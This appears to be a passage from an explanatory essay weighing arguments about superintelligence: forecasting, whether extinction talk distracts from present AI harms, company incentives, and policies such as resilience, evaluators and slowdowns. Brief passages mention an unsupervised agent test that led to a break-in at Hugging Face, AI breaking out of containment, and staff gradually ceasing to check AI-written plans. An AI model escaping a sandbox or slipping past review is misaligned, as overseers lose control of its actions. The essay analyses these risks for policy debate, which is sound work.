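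The same reasoning helps much less with expensive measures. If a pause in AI development cost $2 trillion and halved the same risk, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40%, so the choice would depend on a number that nobody can establish. Human extinction has no agreed figure for the loss, and a large enough one would make any tiny probability justify any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against drastic policies that rest on one person's estimate, and weak against cheap precautions.

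Forecasters can also ask questions whose answers can be scored later. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong general forecasting records estimated how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. If AI does match them, these estimates can be checked within a few years.

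### Interests and shared evidence

Forecasts of enormously powerful AI can help a company attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned of self-improving AI in June. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

Financial interest does not explain everyone's alarm, though. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was willing to lose shares worth $2 million rather than accept a ban on criticising the company. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and a pause of the kind he wants would presumably cost OpenAI a great deal. This is evidence that both men are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

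A more serious weakness is that the November warnings share much of their evidence, so they are not independent of one another. The AI Futures Project said METR's heavily redacted report influenced its update more than any other source. It also gives some weight to what researchers inside AI companies expect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a prominent forecaster who works at METR.

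Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The magazine also found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Sceptics face pressures too. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards criticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay on normal technology into a book, so they also have a public position to defend. Those who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave universities for AI companies, which makes opinion in both places more uniform. Company researchers see unreleased models that academics cannot, which helps them predict next year's AI but gives them no special knowledge of how quickly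 a hospital or a court will change.

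## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present problems

Many critics think warnings about superintelligence do harm whether or not they are correct. They fear that time and money spent on a future machine are taken from people AI already harms, for instance through biased decisions or fake pornography. This criticism combines four claims: that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers and research funders neglect them, that AI companies profit from the talk, and that managers put off decisions about the AI they already have. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first has had a good experimental test.

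### Public concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw no headlines. The others saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject, which was AI's threat to human survival, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's potential harms and benefits.

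People who had read about threats to survival rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those. Overall, participants thought present harms considerably more likely than existential ones.

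One result does suggest a distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points. Given the margin of error implied by the published figures, the true change could lie between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

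Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments cannot show how years of such news would affect people. Participants could also rate every problem nine out of ten, whereas a charity or a parliament has to choose between problems. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

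Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least. An activist who fears superintelligence might therefore win more support by talking about present harms.

### Lawmakers' time and research money

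The charge that talk of superintelligence distracts institutions is harder to test. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, calls AGI in its subtitle an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more specifically that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union centres on speculative future systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple claim that such talk distracts individuals, but provides little evidence about who sets agendas or gets funding.

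In 2023 existential risk from AI came up at the White House and 10 Downing Street, and Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. The Lords evidently thought distraction was possible, but they still paid attention to near-term dangers, including cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation.

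Talk of superintelligence can increase the attention paid to AI's present harms even as it reduces their share of the total. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If excitement about superintelligence raises the total to ten, half of them about superintelligence, the share for present harms falls from 100% to 50%, but the number of hearings on them rises from four to five. Superintelligence distracts from present harms in the strict sense only if total attention to AI grows by less than the amount superintelligence takes up.

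Lawmakers have shown that they can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In autumn 2025, California's governor signed two laws within weeks of each other. One makes developers of the most advanced models publish how they guard against catastrophe, and the other regulates companion chatbots, with rules for users who mention suicide. The EU's AI Act covers software for hiring and credit scoring as well as general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Mapping AI Policy* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts policies by the harm they address, starting with misinformation and disinformation. These examples don't show what lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Finding out would require comparing hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023, and allowing for the enormous growth in the use of AI over the same years.

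The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent for the concern about research money. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the programme in the hope of general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and it did not meet its own goals. Most of the money now going into AGI comes from private investors, who would be unlikely to fund studies of biased hiring software instead. It is more plausible that other research would lose public funding. AI Now worries that officials who believe AGI will soon make the great discoveries may see no need for the government to fund science.

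Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI is too vague to be a research goal and draws effort away from better-defined ones. It cites a poll by an association of AI researchers in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But someone who fears superintelligence could have given the same answer, so the 77% may not all consider it a distraction.

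### What AI companies gain, and what they risk

AI Now's main complaint is about power. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any present harm looks small beside an unlimited future benefit. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing it. If AGI also seems inevitable, because another company will build it if one company does not, governments have an excuse to do nothing.

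AI Now adds that talk of superintelligence casts AI developers as the experts in fields they do not know, in place of the nurses, teachers and others who work in them. It cites a paper in Nature which reported that an AI-driven laboratory had produced more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the paper.

Some of AI Now's supporting claims have held up poorly. It cited scholars who said that large models can only recombine what people have already created, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. But its argument about climate harms is still as strong, because better AI makes the promise of a future solution more believable, which makes it easier for a company to ask for patience now.

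AI Now treats warnings of extinction and promises of abundance as two parts of the same myth, because both make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China. The argument is persuasive for promises of abundance, which give investors a reason to fund the companies. Warnings of extinction are more ambiguous because they give governments a reason to stop the companies, but can also give a company a reason to hurry if it thinks it would be more careful than its rivals.

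*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into a series of premises, then questions the causal link in each. Investment in AI rose around the same time as talk of existential risk, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not automatically take attention away from present harms. OpenAI's agreements with its staff, such as the one Kokotajlo refused to sign, restricted criticism of every kind. If the company had wanted people to discuss extinction instead of present harms, it would have had little reason to restrict criticism about both. The paper accepts that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

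A different objection is that AI companies can cause harm by pursuing superintelligence, even if they never reach it. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic are many innovations away from superintelligence, if it is possible at all. He wrote the essay in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said that the AI they were building might kill billions of people. Newport thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He compares the test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

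Newport admits that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may also have put pressure on it to do well in the test, but says his sources have convinced him that ideology matters more. Outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more, because a company that cared only about money might have behaved the same way. One reader replied that companies have to test what unsupervised agents can do, since criminals and hostile states will use them regardless. This is a good reason to run such tests, but not in a badly sealed environment.

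Newport gives little argument for his confidence that superintelligence is far off, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as a cliché from the 1960s without discussing how much AI already contributes to AI research. His point about reckless experiments does not depend on that confidence, because such experiments are even more dangerous if superintelligence is close. His argument also gives regulators a reason to take the companies' beliefs about superintelligence seriously, since those beliefs may affect how the companies run their tests.

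### Managers who put off decisions

In *Confronting Impossible Futures*, a 2024 essay, Ethan Mollick wrote that organisations often plan a decade or more ahead, but that very few had seriously considered what they would do if AI kept improving. He blamed believers and sceptics alike, saying they "invite you to do no planning at all", because planning seems impossible if a machine god is coming and unnecessary if AI is a fad. In an article reprinted in DesPardes' *We’re Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse*, he adds that talk of apocalypse "robs most of us of our agency", since it leaves every important decision to a few dozen executives and officials.

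In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *AGI Without Singularity* (2026), Mollick worried that people were overlooking the possibility of AGI without a singularity and so putting off decisions they needed to make now. Global Advisors (2026) reports his view that even if AI development stopped today, existing systems would still bring a decade of upheaval in jobs, privacy and security.

His evidence for neglect comes mainly from conversations with managers and officials, and nobody has measured how many managers delay because of talk of superintelligence. He also offers other explanations. AI companies had published very little guidance for people who are not programmers, so most of those he met had no idea what current models could do. Few people in his audiences had spent the ten or so hours he thinks it takes to find out. Models also failed at some simple tasks, which made them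 easy to dismiss. Some organisations adopt AI too quickly instead, such as the hospitals that installed Epic's first sepsis tool without testing it on their own patients.

Many decisions about AI do not depend on who is right about takeoff. Suppose the company that takes 20 days to approve a supplier could redesign the process for $300,000 and save $30,000 a month. It would recover the cost in ten months. If it waited a year to see what the next models could do, it would lose $360,000 in savings. A training centre that needs eight years to pay for itself is much riskier, because the jobs it trains people for may have changed by then. Mollick recommends testing plans against four futures, in which AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially or reaches AGI. The redesign makes sense in nearly all of them, even if AGI is a year away.

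### The charge in reverse

People who fear superintelligence can make the same complaint about their critics. In 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that, as a basic rule of risk management, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, Nature would have to show that catastrophe is improbable enough to ignore despite its size, not just that present harms are more certain.

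This argument is stronger because nobody could correct the mistake after a successful takeover. By contrast, if a hiring program discriminates, a government can ban it the next year, which is too late for some applicants but protects the rest. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build up the staff and institutions to oversee very powerful AI, so they cannot wait until it exists. That is a good argument for hiring experts early but a weaker one for detailed rules, because nobody knows exactly what the systems will be able to do. Price's rule is also no guide to how much to spend on an unlikely disaster.

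The two concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms to society could make other catastrophes more likely or worse. If disinformation destroys trust in public health officials, for example, a dangerous pandemic will be harder to stop. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats claims of distraction as generally false unless somebody shows otherwise. Gilardi takes a similar view of his own results in a University of Zurich press release, saying that the debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

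How far the concerns call for the same measures depends on the measure.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Better computer security | Stops criminals from stealing data and money | Makes it harder for an AI to break out or break in |
| Compulsory reports of incidents | Reveals faults in products that people already use | Gives early warning that companies are losing control |
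| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Finds unsafe products before release | Finds dangerous models that a company uses only internally |
| Checks on hiring software for bias | Protects job applicants | Almost none |
| Limits on how fast companies build stronger models | Little, since the existing models remain in use | Gives people more time to prepare |

Supporters of the first three have good reason to work together. The charge of distraction, in either direction, is most plausible for the last two, which compete for political effort.

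### Policies that might rest on a mistake

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures and set out their alternative in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were answering a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but wants the government to restrict which models companies may release, because AI keeps developing unexpected abilities. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with their essay, quotes their three objections to "extraordinary" intervention. Such intervention, they argue, restricts activity because of expected harms rather than harms that have happened, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

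Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. A hospital with good backups and a way to work on paper can recover from a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or an AI. If they are right that AI will spread slowly, governments get this protection without giving a few officials and companies control of the technology. In their original essay, they also made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which is very useful however fast AI improves.

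If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about takeoff, resilience would still help, but probably not enough. They themselves discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for this kind of protection, and hospitals take years to replace their systems. Their preference for acting on harms that have already happened is a more serious problem, because a fast takeoff might leave no time to respond after the first serious harm.

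That preference now rules out fewer policies than it did when they wrote. Mollick writes in *Agency and agents* that the incidents of summer 2026 show AI's security and control risks "are not hypothetical". A law requiring AI companies to contain the models they test would now meet all three of their objections, because it would respond to a demonstrated harm, it would restrict only the companies responsible, and a parliament could pass it in the ordinary way.

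*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology but says their resilience policies may be correct, because a country facing abnormally powerful attacks must not slow down its own defences.

Dean Ball would regulate the way AI companies work. In Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, the normal pattern in history, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the rails for new lines. In strong recursion, a technology could plan and carry out the development of its own successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that people usually do the specifying, so he counts the finding as good evidence of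 weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

Ball wants the largest AI companies to admit independent evaluators to their development teams, report alarming incidents even when no harm results, keep their systems secure and submit to audits. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also use AI to monitor their agents and do safety research. He works at OpenAI, so he has an interest in avoiding such a ban. However, he writes in a personal capacity and would forbid companies from handing control of development to AI.

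His distinction gives lawmakers a reasonably clear line, but a company could cross it gradually, as staff approve more of an AI's plans and read fewer of them. If they rejected one plan in ten in January and one in a thousand by December, either the plans would have become much better or the staff would have stopped checking. Evaluators could find out which by planting faulty plans and counting how many the staff caught.

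If Ball is too worried and progress soon slows, his measures will have placed little burden on the companies and caught some ordinary faults. If he is too relaxed, they may not be enough. He accepts that weak recursion alone could make progress faster than ever over the next year or so, and make AI much more dangerous in fields such as biomedicine and chemical design. Evaluators could warn the public about this, but they could not stop it unless somebody also gave them the power to.

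Supporters of "pacing the frontier" want governments and AI companies to slow the improvement of the strongest models so that alignment research can catch up. Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that this would do little against an intelligence explosion. If AI progressed at half its present speed, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith, like Vinge, does not believe governments could enforce one.

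His arithmetic is right, but a delay can be valuable if people use the extra time. Suppose an explosion is two years away at the present speed and the safety research needed will take three. Halving the speed of AI progress moves the explosion to four years away, and the research finishes with a year to spare. But if the research relies so heavily on the best AI that it also slows by half, it will take six years and the delay gains nothing. In this example, the slowdown works only if safety research loses no more than a quarter of its speed. Smith doubts that any alignment research done beforehand could make an explosion safe.

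If no explosion is coming, a slowdown would bring losses without that benefit. The losses may be smaller than its opponents expect, especially if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly. Organisations that need years to absorb the models they already have would lose little if the next ones came later. Mathematics, drug research and cyberdefence would lose more, because a few specialists can use a better model as soon as it appears. A slowdown could also do real damage if only the more careful companies or countries observed it.

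Smith also questions whether the debate about intelligence explosions is useful. Nobody calls AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress continues at its present steady rate. If so, governments need to prepare for superhuman AI whichever side of the debate is right.

His argument is convincing for a minister deciding whether to protect hospitals or hire AI experts, but less so for an AI company deciding how much of its research to hand over to its own models. If the feedback is weak, a mistake might waste some money and a few months of work, and the company could take back control. If the feedback is strong, the company might not discover the mistake until it can no longer take back control.
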